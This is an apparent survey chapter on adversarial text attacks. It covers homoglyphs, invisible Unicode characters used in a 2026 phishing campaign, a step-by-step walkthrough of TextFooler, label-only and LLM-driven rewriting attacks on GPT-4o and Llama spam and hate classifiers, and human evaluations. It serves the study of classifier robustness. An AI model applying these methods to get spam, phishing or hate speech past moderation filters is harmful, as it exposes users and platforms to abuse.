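Homoglyphs are characters that look the same to a reader but have different codes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letters "a". A computer therefore treats them as unrelated. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) studied homoglyphs and three other ways to change a text's codes without changing its appearance.

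An attacker can insert invisible characters, which take up no space on the screen. A second method is to add codes that control the direction of writing. These let Arabic and English share a line, for example, but an attacker can also use them to store letters in one order and display them in another. A third method is to add deletion codes. If an attacker stores "funXding" with a backspace after the "X", a program that processes the backspace will display "funding".

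Boucher and colleagues found that three such changes were enough to make most of the models they tested useless. The attacks worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google as well as on open-source models.

*Fall of Giants* (2021), published two months before *Bad Characters*, used invisible characters against commercial text-analysis services. It identifies 24 suitable characters. It also mentions that in late 2018 the security company Avanan found phishers putting invisible characters in the middle of malicious web addresses to get past the filters in Microsoft's Office 365.

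An attacker can insert hidden codes at random or search for the best places. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes a search by differential evolution, which starts with a set of candidate edits, combines them to make new ones and keeps those that most lower the score of the correct label, within a cap on the number of changes. The attacker needs only the classifier's scores. The paper uses this search to hide evidence from an automated fact-checker, and the selected edits were often in names and main verbs, the words that linked the evidence to the claim. Charmer (2024) also treats the choice of character edits as an optimisation problem.

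Homoglyphs can work even without a search. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested a RoBERTa classifier that tries to detect text written by AI. They replaced a fixed share of the characters in AI-written texts with homoglyphs and counted how many texts the classifier then labelled as human:

| Characters replaced | Average number per text | Texts that evaded detection | Average detector score |
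|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 15 | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 30 | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60 | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89 | 41% | 0.584 |

Evasion levels off at about 41%, and Creanga and Dinu do not explain why. The last column shows the classifier's average score, where a score near 1 means it is confident that a text is AI-written. In every row, this average is close to the share of texts still detected. At a replacement rate of 20%, for example, the average score is 0.59 and the detection rate is 59%. This would happen if nearly every text scored close to 0 or 1. The homoglyphs seem to have completely flipped the classification of some texts while hardly affecting the scores of others, and beyond a certain point extra replacements flipped almost no more texts.

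It is unclear what protected the other texts. The classifier may tend to label unusual text as AI-written. It gave that label to 76% of a sample of academic abstracts written by humans, so it was already unreliable.

The same classifier withstood changes to wording much better. Only 5% of texts evaded it after a language model rewrote them three times to sound more human. A search for damaging word swaps found nothing worth changing in 49 of 50 texts. Creanga and Dinu conclude that the signal is spread across the whole text rather than concentrated in a few giveaway words. Homoglyphs scattered through a text can disrupt such a signal in many places.

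### The "funding" campaign of 2026

In 2026, Microsoft described a phishing campaign whose senders offered business loans and lines of credit. They inserted an invisible character (U+E0020) into financial words, so that filters received "funding" as "fun", the hidden character and "ding".

The code belongs to the Tags block, a little-used part of the Unicode standard, which gives every character a number. The block contains invisible copies of the ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks, which its designers meant for labelling the language of a text. It became well known among security researchers in 2025 because attackers could use it to write instructions that AI assistants could read but people could not see. Microsoft found the campaign while looking for such instructions, but in the messages it examined, the senders had used the characters only to break up words.

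Microsoft's first detection rule flagged every email that contained a character from the block. It often caught harmless messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same invisible characters. After Microsoft excluded those emojis, the remaining matches came mostly from email-security systems and from researchers testing the technique.

On February 8, 2026, the rule matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million. In the first weeks, the campaign sent between 1 million and 2.37 million messages on a typical weekday, peaking on February 26. It sent almost none at weekends. Volume then declined gradually and was about 80% lower by late March. It dropped sharply after May 15, though some messages with the hidden character still appeared in June.

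Most of the messages came from domains with names such as "yourlocfunding" and "rocketboostfunding", made by combining words from a small set of financial terms. Microsoft counted 148 of these domains on the first day. The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing service, so the messages came from servers with a good reputation and the links in them went through ActiveCampaign's tracking addresses.

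The trick seems to have achieved little against Microsoft's filters. Layers of protection that did not depend on catching the hidden characters flagged over 99% of the messages. These layers checked the reputation of senders and links, classified the text, or looked for impersonation of known brands. Microsoft can also take a picture of a message and read the words from the image, where invisible characters make no difference. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its own moderation system gave the same verdicts with and without the hidden characters.

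Microsoft sells the filters it is evaluating and does not give separate results for its text classifier, so its report doesn't show how often the hidden character would have misled a classifier working alone. The senders kept using the character for three months, which may mean that it helped against other companies' filters, or just that it took them no effort. The wider campaign began before they adopted it and continued after they dropped it.

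Hidden characters can make a message easier to catch. They are so rare in ordinary email that finding them is a strong warning sign, whereas a misspelling might be an honest mistake.

### Random typos in current language models

Large language models can also classify text if the user gives them a list of labels. Their training data contains many misspellings, and they usually handle random ones, but how well they do so varies by language, task and model.

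In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families on seven kinds of multiple-choice task in French, including rating reviews and answering questions about a passage. They introduced typos into about 10% of the words by replacing letters with neighbours on a French keyboard. This lowered accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 percentage points, depending on the model. Leaving out accents or apostrophes did less harm.

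The models had been unsure of most of the answers that changed from right to wrong. Yu and colleagues sorted the correct answers by the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices, which is a form of the margin described earlier. In every model, the quarter with the smallest gaps had the highest rate of new errors. Random typos change the margin slightly and in no particular direction, so they mainly affect texts already close to the boundary.

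Yu and colleagues left numbers and certain key words unchanged so that the correct answers would stay valid. The test therefore probably understates the harm from typos in everyday use.

Short requests provide less context for working out a damaged word. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 models on 500 voice-assistant requests averaging about seven words. The models had to choose each request's purpose, such as setting an alarm, from 60 options. Adding random typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 to about 26 percentage points among the 28 models that had at least moderate accuracy on the original requests.

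A model's accuracy on clean text was a poor predictor of its tolerance of typos. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on the original requests but lost 11.7 points when typos were added, while the later Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 1.3. Ganesh and colleagues generated one random set of typos, so the exact ranking might change with another. They also report that converting the text to lower case did not change the results at all for any of the 28 models, which suggests that the requests already contained no capital letters.

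The effect of a character change depends on the writing system. In Korean, letters called jamo are grouped into syllable blocks. Typists enter each letter separately, so a slip can change part of a block. For example, dropping the last letter of 감 gives 가, which is also a valid syllable. Other slips leave loose letters between the blocks, a pattern that rarely appears in the text tokenisers normally process.

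Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, added five kinds of typing error to 35,030 exam questions and tested four models. Accuracy fell steadily as the errors became more frequent. With errors in a quarter of the syllables, it fell by at most 10 percentage points. Removing the spaces between words had almost no effect, even though it makes Korean harder for people to read.

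The two studies differ on whether larger models handle these changes better. In French, the larger models in each family lost less accuracy when typos and missing marks were frequent. In Korean, a model with 7.8 billion parameters lost more than a 2.4-billion-parameter model from the same family when letters within a syllable changed places. The largest model had 32 billion parameters in the French test and 9 billion in the intent study, so neither provides much evidence about the strongest commercial models.

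Lee and Lee also found that typos leave a trace in a model's internal activations. A simple classifier trained on those activations could usually tell questions with typos from clean ones, and it worked even on a kind of typo left out of its training. The trace differed from the pattern seen when the model got a clean question wrong.

### When someone chooses the edits

A classifier that tolerates random typos can still fail on deliberate ones. Le and colleagues tested both kinds on Perspective, Google's service for detecting toxic comments. Replacing half of the words in a comment with misspellings picked at random from those written by real people lowered the service's precision from 0.95 to 0.82. Using the combined ANTHRO and TextBugger attack to choose the edits lowered it to 0.12.

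More recent evidence comes from teachers who want to stop students from pasting homework into chatbots. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) first altered the text of well-known textbook questions, but ChatGPT and Gemini could still answer a question after nearly every character had changed and people found it hard to read. The chatbots could also supply a missing word, apparently because the question had appeared so often in their training data.

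Alexander and colleagues used this ability against the chatbots. In one classic puzzle, the solver must say whether someone with an 8-gallon jug of water and two smaller empty jugs can measure out exactly 4 gallons. They replaced the "8" with an unusual character that looks like a "6". A student sees a question about a 6-gallon jug, but Gemini did not recognise the character. It filled in the number from context, as a human reader does with a typo, and so answered the familiar question about an 8-gallon jug.

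They eventually misled each chatbot on all 69 questions, taking an average of 1.5 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.7 for Gemini and changing about three characters. It is unclear how much the look-alike characters contributed, because they often reworded a question before adding one and do not report how often the chatbots failed on the reworded version with ordinary digits. The smallest number of changed characters was zero, which suggests that look-alike characters did not cause some of the wrong answers.

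Adding more edits sometimes made the attack weaker. One question was to find the sum of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. When Alexander and colleagues replaced every "1" in the numerators with a character that looks like a "7", ChatGPT read it as π, treated it as a common factor and did the rest of the calculation correctly. When they replaced only the first, ChatGPT treated the character as a display error and solved the textbook problem.

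## Synonym substitution: choosing the words and searching for a label change

A spell-checker can find a misspelling, and inspecting the character codes reveals a hidden character. Neither check detects a synonym substitution, because the altered text contains only ordinary words. But the attacker has to find a substitute that keeps the meaning and lowers the classifier's score for the correct label.

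A synonym-substitution attack combines a source of substitutes for each word, constraints that reject unsuitable ones, and a search algorithm that decides which of the rest to try. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, warn that researchers who present a new search algorithm often change the source of substitutes or the constraints as well. If the new attack then succeeds more often, the reason may be a better search or just a looser standard for what counts as a synonym.

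### Where the candidate words come from

An obvious source of substitute words is a thesaurus such as WordNet, a lexical database of English that groups words by shared meaning. However, WordNet offers few synonyms for a word and none for many, such as proper nouns, according to Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*.

Embeddings supply as many candidates as the attacker wants, since every word has nearest neighbours. But those neighbours can include opposites, because words such as "fast" and "slow" appear in similar sentences. Roth and colleagues note that "English", "American" and "Australian" also end up close together. The usual remedy is counter-fitting, which uses lists of known synonyms and antonyms to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart.

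Zang and colleagues took their candidates from HowNet, a database that labels more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, or basic units of meaning. One word can replace another if a sense of the first has the same sememes as a sense of the second. HowNet covers all kinds of words, so it yields more substitutes than WordNet.

A fourth source of replacement words is a masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to fill in missing words. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used BERT to attack classifiers built on BERT, and an attack called BAE appeared the same year. The attacker usually hides a word and takes the model's top suggestions for the gap. These suggestions fit the rest of the sentence and are usually common words, but they take longer to compute and the attacker cannot reuse them in another text.

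However, a word can fit the gap without meaning the same thing. "The acting is terrible" is as natural as "The acting is superb". In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) found that BAE had changed "tears" to "greed" in one film review and "powerful" to "short" in another.

Masked models are particularly useful for languages without large thesauri. Bangla is one of these, although more than 230 million people speak it. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) attacked five Bangla sentiment classifiers, and BAE reached a success rate of 54.2%. MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, withstood the attacks much better than the models made specifically for Bangla.

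### TextFooler, step by step

The best-known synonym attack is TextFooler, which *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented as a simple baseline for later work. It needs the classifier's scores but not its internals.

1. Query the classifier with the original text, then with each word deleted in turn. The more the correct label's score falls, the more important the word.
2. Sort the words by importance and drop function words such as "the" and "when".
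3. Take the most important word and find up to 50 neighbours in a set of counter-fitted embeddings. Each must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.
4. Discard any candidate that is a different part of speech.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the text. Discard it if a sentence encoder (a model that compares whole sentences) rates the new text as too different. Query the classifier with the rest.
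6. If any candidate changes the label, choose the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the score most and go back to step 3 with the next word.

TextFooler ranks words the way DeepWordBug does, but deletes each word instead of replacing it with the "unknown" token. If deleting a word flips the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's ranking score, which moves the word further up the list.

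As an invented example, suppose a classifier with two labels, whose scores add up to 1, gives "A funny and moving film with a superb cast" a score of 0.94 for positive. Deleting the five content words has these effects:

| Word deleted | Score for positive | Importance | Substitutes that pass the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.71 | 0.23 | 6 |
| moving | 0.80 | 0.14 | 5 |
| funny | 0.86 | 0.08 | 4 |
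| cast | 0.92 | 0.02 | 2 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.01 | 3 |

TextFooler starts with "superb". None of its six substitutes flips the label, but "splendid" lowers the score to 0.58, so TextFooler keeps it and moves on to "moving". Two of the five substitutes now flip the label: "stirring" gives 0.39 and "touching" gives 0.43. TextFooler chooses "touching", despite its smaller effect, because the sentence encoder scores that version as closer to the original. The result is "A funny and touching film with a splendid cast", which the classifier labels negative. The margin fell from 0.88 to 0.16 with the first substitution and to −0.14 with the second.

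The attack took 21 queries: one for the original text, nine for the deletions, six for "superb" and five for "moving". Testing every combination of the 20 substitutes would have taken 2,519 queries.

The sentence encoder makes the attack harder. When Jin and colleagues removed this check, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the average number of queries fell from 166 to 131. But the substitutions were also worse. In a description of animated faces, the attack changed "very expressive" to "very diction", whereas the full version had changed it to "very affective".

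### What TextFooler did to BERT in 2019

BERT was then among the strongest language models available. Jin and colleagues trained it on five classification tasks and attacked 1,000 texts from each:

| Task | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 87% | 16.7% | 166 |
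| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 87% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The success rate here is the fall in accuracy divided by the accuracy before the attack. For short film reviews, it is (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or 87%. Jin and colleagues use the term differently, and their success rates seem to include texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

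On the fake-news task, making BERT label a real article as fake was much easier than making it label a fake article as real. The combined success rate of 80% therefore overstates how often the attack would get a false story past a filter.

The examples did not transfer well between classifiers of film reviews. BERT mislabelled 9.8% of the long reviews that TextFooler had altered to mislead an older kind of neural network, hardly more than the 9.1% of unaltered reviews it mislabelled. In the other pairings among the three networks, the share ranged from 12% to 25%. It was higher, between 32% and 51%, for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one short sentence follows from another. A writer who has to rely on a surrogate model therefore cannot expect success rates close to those in the table.

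Taking candidates from a masked model seems to reduce the number of queries the attack needs. *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (Waghela, Sen and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for BERT-Attack on several of the same tasks, with almost identical accuracies before the attack. On long film reviews, BERT-Attack cut accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, using 454 queries. On news topics, it cut accuracy to 10.6% by changing 15.4% of the words, using 213 queries. The paper's own attack lowered accuracy further with fewer changes, but it chooses words by their gradients and so needs access to the model's internals.

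### Other ways to search

TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one, which shows how much the classifier depends on the word but not whether any acceptable substitute would have much effect. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), an attack from 2019, measures both. It replaces each word with the "unknown" token to see how much the word matters, tries all its WordNet synonyms to find the most damaging one, and multiplies the two effects to get the word's rank. In the invented example, this would take 30 queries before the first change. According to Roth and colleagues, PWWS also replaces names with names of the same kind that are common in texts with a different label.

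An ordinary greedy search tests every substitute at every position without ranking the words first, makes the best change, and starts again from the altered text. For the same review, the first change would take 20 queries and the second would take 14 if "superb" was replaced first. The number of queries grows roughly with the square of the text's length, whereas TextFooler's grows in proportion to the length. Beam search, which HotFlip can also use, keeps several of the best texts after each round instead of one. It can find pairs of changes that work well together even if neither is the best single change, but it needs several times as many queries.

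Alzantot and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It starts with 60 versions of a text, each with one word changed. For each change, the algorithm picks a word at random and finds its eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. It uses a language model to select the four that best fit the sentence, then chooses the one that most raises the score of the wrong label. If none of the 60 versions flips the label, the algorithm picks pairs of parents, favouring those with higher scores for the wrong label. It builds each new text by taking every word at random from one parent or the other, then changes one more word. It also keeps the best text of each generation unchanged, and it stops after at most 20 generations.

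The genetic attack succeeded 97% of the time against a film-review classifier that was 90% accurate, and changed an average of 14.7% of the words. Repeatedly applying the same word-changing step to a single text succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words. On textual entailment, where the sentences averaged nine words and the classifier was 83% accurate, the attack succeeded 70% of the time. Adv4SG, a tool that helps writers hide personal traits, also uses a genetic search.

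Zang and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, an algorithm inspired by flocks of birds. Each of 60 "particles" is a version of the text. It remembers the best version it has been so far, and all the particles share a record of the best version that any of them has found. In each round, a particle may copy words from its own best version and from the shared one. Early rounds favour its own, which spreads the search out, and later rounds favour the shared one. Particles also make random changes, with a probability that falls as the text drifts from the original. For a text of $D$ words with $E$ of them changed, it is

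$$P = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{2E}{D}\right)$$

A 20-word review with four changed words has a 60% chance of another random change, and one with ten changed words has no chance of one. With candidate words from HowNet, the swarm search misled one film-review classifier every time.

### Which search works best

These results are weak evidence of how well the searches work, because each attack had its own candidate words and constraints. For instance, Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler succeeded more often than the genetic attack on film reviews and changed about a third as many words. But the genetic attack used a language model to filter words, while TextFooler used a sentence encoder, so the search was not the only difference.

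*TextAttack* (2020) describes a software library that makes a fairer test possible. It breaks each attack into interchangeable parts, and lists the genetic attack as a search algorithm, a source of candidates and six constraints. These include a 20% cap on changed words and a rule against changing the same word twice. Yoo and colleagues used this library to swap one search for another and leave everything else alone. These are their results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with candidates from WordNet:

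| Search | Attack success rate | Queries per successful attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.9% | 118 | 11.2% |
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 54.3% | 238 | 9.4% |
| PWWS ranking | 58.2% | 395 | 6.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 6.7% |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% |
| Beam search (eight texts) | 67.3% | 9,674 | 4.5% |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 9.7% |

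The figures for words changed cover only reviews that every search had managed to flip.

At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per query, an average successful attack would cost about $29 with the swarm and 24 cents with the deletion ranking. The swarm's advantage was also unusually large on these reviews. Across all the tests except one outlier, it needed 6.3 times as many queries as beam search and succeeded only slightly more often. The genetic algorithm did even worse, using more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 tests and achieving a higher success rate in only one. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and a ranking for anything longer than a few sentences.

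The table seems to contradict another of Jin and colleagues' findings. When they chose words at random instead of by importance, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews under attack was 68.3% rather than 11.5%. In Yoo and colleagues' test, random order succeeded almost as often as the deletion ranking. The results probably differ because Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed, while Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue until it had tried every word, so it could start with the wrong words and still succeed. Ranking did help when the candidates came from HowNet: the deletion ranking succeeded 91.9% of the time and random order 72.3%.

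The source of the candidate words affected the success rate more than the search method did. The same greedy search succeeded 39.5% of the time with counter-fitted embeddings, 63.2% with WordNet and 93.2% with HowNet. The constraints also differed somewhat and were strictest for the embeddings, so the candidates do not explain the whole gap. HowNet's higher rate does not make it the better source, since it may come from substitutes that are not true synonyms.

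Later attacks were designed to use fewer queries. *BufferSearch* (2023) describes another score-based attack and reports that it succeeded several times as often as TextFooler and PWWS when the attacker could make only a few queries.

### With labels only and few queries

Many commercial services return only a label, without scores, and an attacker who sends many similar queries risks detection. Without scores, deleting words one at a time reveals little about which words matter, because a single deletion seldom changes the label. Most label-only attacks therefore replace words with random synonyms until the label changes, then try to bring the text closer to the original while keeping the wrong label.

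Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, argue that earlier attacks waste queries in this second stage because they settle one word at a time and never return to it. Their attack, also called LBA, takes a random walk through the possible texts. At each step, it proposes a new synonym for one of the changed words and calculates, without querying the classifier, how promising the new text $z'$ is compared with the current text $z$:

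$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{A(z')\,Q(z')\,g(z \mid z')}{A(z)\,Q(z)\,g(z' \mid z)}\right)$$

$A$ depends on how often changes at that position have appeared in texts that flipped the label. $Q$ measures quality, with half its weight on making few changes and the rest on sentence similarity, grammar and fluency. The two $g$ terms adjust for the chances of moving in each direction and favour texts that stay close to the original in meaning. LBA queries the classifier only if $\alpha$ exceeds a random number. It sometimes accepts a less promising text, which keeps it from getting stuck. Each successful flip improves its estimate of which positions matter.

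Guo and colleagues tested LBA on 500 texts from each of four datasets. These are the results against BERT with their smallest query budgets, which include the queries needed to find the first flip:

| Task | Query budget | Success rate, label-only attacks | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, best earlier label-only attack | Success rate, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 91% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 14% |
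| News topics | 100 | 78% | 14.3% | 25.4% | 16% |
| Yelp reviews | 200 | 97% | 8.2% | 17.2% | 32% |
| Long film reviews | 400 | 87% | 4.2% | 14.1% | 40% |

LBA and the other label-only methods have identical success rates because they all begin with the same random substitutions, so LBA improves only the quality of the text. On short reviews, its advantage shrinks as more queries are allowed. With 150 queries, LBA changed 12.1% of the words, while the best competing method changed 14.4%.

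TextFooler did badly here even though it has access to the classifier's scores. Ranking the words takes one query per word, which uses up more than half of a 400-query budget on an average long review before TextFooler tries any synonyms. When it succeeded, it changed fewer words than LBA.

The BERT models came from the TextAttack library. In tests by Singh and colleagues, the library's BERT misclassified 15.8% of unaltered short movie reviews and 4.9% of unaltered news items.

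Guo and colleagues also used the smallest budgets to attack three chat models. On short film reviews, the success rates were 90% for Llama 2 (the 7-billion-parameter version), 97% for Vicuna and 72% for a model they call GPT-4o. On Yelp reviews, they were 63%, 75% and 51%. The third model needed the most editing, with LBA changing about a fifth of the words. It is unclear which model this was, because the paper gives its full name as GPT-4o-mini-tts, the name of a text-to-speech model. The paper reports that GPT-4o's error rate on unaltered texts was 8.5% for short film reviews and 1.6% for Yelp reviews.

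### A genetic algorithm from 2026

Singh and colleagues returned to genetic search with their GAversary attack. Like the 2018 version, it uses the classifier's scores and counter-fitted embeddings, but it looks for words that fit the surrounding text instead of neighbours of the original word. It hides the original word, estimates an embedding for the gap from up to four words on either side, and takes the words closest to that estimate. It does not check parts of speech or sentence similarity. The paper gives the population as 60 texts in one place and 20 in another, so the exact settings are uncertain.

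They compared GAversary with BAE and with A2T, an attack from 2021 that ranks words by their gradients. These are the results for BERT:

| Task | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | A2T | 84.2% | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| | BAE | 84.2% | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| | GAversary | 84.2% | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |
| News topics | A2T | 95.1% | 82.9% | 7.7% | 27 |
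| | BAE | 95.1% | 81.6% | 7.3% | 123 |
| | GAversary | 95.1% | 73.2% | 12.3% | 218 |

GAversary lowered accuracy the most, but it also changed the most words, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from its genetic search. Seven years earlier, TextFooler had cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews to 11.5% while changing fewer words and using only slightly more queries than GAversary. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different copies of BERT, but it casts doubt on Singh and colleagues' claim that GAversary is more effective than the state of the art, since they did not test it against TextFooler.

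Some of GAversary's substitutions were apt, such as "ultimate frontier" for "final frontier", but others were plain mistakes. It replaced "the" with "per" several times, as in "cascade over per screen effortlessly".

### Language models that write the adversarial text

A language model can combine all three parts of the attack by rewriting the whole text and judging the result. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of this attack on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which classified texts by following written instructions. The attacker sees only the labels these classifiers return.

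Dynamic Deceptor, the more elaborate version, uses language models in four roles. The first explains why the target model probably gave the text its label, such as spam. The second turns that explanation into instructions for disguising the text, and the third carries them out. The fourth scores the new text from 1 to 10 for similarity to the original, and the attack requires a score of at least 6 or 7. If the label has not changed or the similarity is too low, the models try again, up to eight times. Static Deceptor omits the first two roles and gives the rewriting model fixed instructions and feedback.

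The test texts were all harmful: spam, hateful tweets, toxic comments and false political claims. The error rates before the attack therefore measure how many harmful texts the models missed, but not how many harmless ones they flagged.

| Task | Target model | Error before attack | Success, Dynamic Deceptor | Success, Static Deceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | GPT-4o | 1% | 52% | 25% |
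| | Llama-3-70B | 4% | 64% | 74% |
| Other spam | GPT-4o | 5% | 47% | 44% |
| | Llama-3-70B | 1% | 61% | 75% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | GPT-4o | 7% | 97% | 92% |
| | Llama-3-70B | 11% | 99% | 90% |
| Toxic comments | GPT-4o | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| | Llama-3-70B | 0% | 86% | 60% |
| False political claims | GPT-4o | 13% | 65% | 63% |
| | Llama-3-70B | 31% | 100% | 100% |

An earlier attack, PromptAttack, prompts a language model for typos, synonyms or paraphrases without this kind of feedback. It succeeded about 1% of the time at best. Trial and error against the target seems to matter even when a capable model writes the text.

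The success rates of the two Deceptors are inflated, however, because some of the rewritten texts were no longer harmful. In one example, the rewriting model, instructed to remove any offensive language from a tweet, replaced an insult with "this person", so a classifier that then calls the tweet inoffensive is right. In another, the false claim that a congressman was "responsible for" a federal loan guarantee became the claim that he "supported" it. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that the hateful and toxic texts became milder, and that the rewritten spam often had placeholders in place of links and phone numbers. In many of Static Deceptor's successes against Llama-3-70B on spam, only fragments of the original message remained, yet Llama had rated the two versions as very similar.

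For the hateful tweets rewritten to mislead Llama-3-70B, the sentence encoder that TextFooler uses gave an average similarity to the original of only 0.10, while Llama's own scores averaged 7.7 out of 10. Sultana and colleagues reply that such encoders are unreliable, and show that this one gave a score of 0.82 to two sentences that described the same project as a complete success and a complete failure. They are right about the encoder, but its flaws don't show that Llama's scores are reliable.

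The rewritten texts misled other classifiers between 68% and 100% of the time, far more often than TextFooler's examples did. Loss of meaning may also explain this, because any competent classifier should stop labelling a tweet offensive once the insult is gone.

These attacks send at most about ten texts to the target model, but make many calls to the models that do the rewriting. Dynamic Deceptor cost an average of seven cents per text with GPT-4o, and Static Deceptor cost one and a half cents.

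Neither Guo and colleagues nor Sultana and colleagues tested a model from a later generation than GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 are several generations newer and may be better at both recognising and writing disguised spam, so these success rates are a poor guide to how often such attacks would work today.

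## Whether people still read the same meaning

Papers that introduce attacks usually claim that people would still give the altered texts their original labels. Jin and colleagues say that TextFooler preserves the content, the grammar and the label a human reader would choose. There was often little evidence for these claims. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, counted the participants in evaluations of earlier attacks and found two for TextFooler, three each for BAE, BERT-Attack and the particle swarm attack, and none for DeepWordBug.

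### Four different claims

"The text is still readable" can mean that people can make out the words, that they would give the text the same label, that it means the same as before, or that nobody would suspect tampering. An edit can pass one of these tests and fail another. These are invented edits to the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb":

| New ending | Can people read it? | Same label? | Same meaning? | Looks untouched? |
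|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the acting is 5up3rb" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "the singing is superb" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "the acting is adequate" | Yes | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| "the acting is gargantuan" | Yes | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| "the qctjng is zupxrv" | Hardly | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |

Real attacks also produce both edits that keep the meaning and edits that change it. Morris and colleagues show that changing "film" to "films" in a review that begins "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped BERT's label. Few readers would object to that edit. TextFooler also turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The new phrase is readable, but it is no longer praise and doesn't sound like something a critic would write.

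### What readers said about published attacks

Morris and colleagues asked people recruited online whether altered reviews preserved the meaning of the originals. Ten people judged each pair, shown side by side with the differences highlighted, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of the 2018 genetic attack 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed.

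They also mixed original short film reviews with ones that TextFooler had altered, and asked people which were which. People suspected 57% of the altered reviews and 19% of the originals.

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a larger study. They recruited 378 adults and used nine word-level attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews, with texts of at most 50 words. Each person saw five original and five altered texts in random order, labelled each as positive or negative, and said whether a computer had changed it. Later they compared other altered texts with the originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 to 4. These are the results for six of the attacks:

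| Attack | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 86% | 62% | 2.47 |
| Genetic (a faster version) | 84% | 47% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 75% | 66% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71% | 64% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | 64% | 69% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55% | 51% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 72% | 60% | 2.11 |
| Original texts | 89% | 21% | – |

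With two labels, 55% is barely better than guessing. BAE substitutes words that fit the sentence but may change its meaning. Readers therefore suspected its texts less often than most, but often couldn't tell what the reviewer had thought. Readers labelled TextFooler's texts correctly almost as often as the originals, but most of the texts looked altered to them. The particle swarm attack, which had the highest success rate in the comparison of search methods, did badly on all three measures.

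Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers gave 28% of the altered texts a different label from the original. That figure overstates the harm, because readers also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts. The study may also overstate how suspicious readers would be in practice. Participants grew more suspicious as the number of edits rose, and the study included as many heavily edited texts, with up to 40% of the words changed, as lightly edited ones. Participants also knew that a computer had altered some of the texts, which someone reading email does not know.

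### The case that BERT is robust

The most negative finding is from Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), who conclude in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning.

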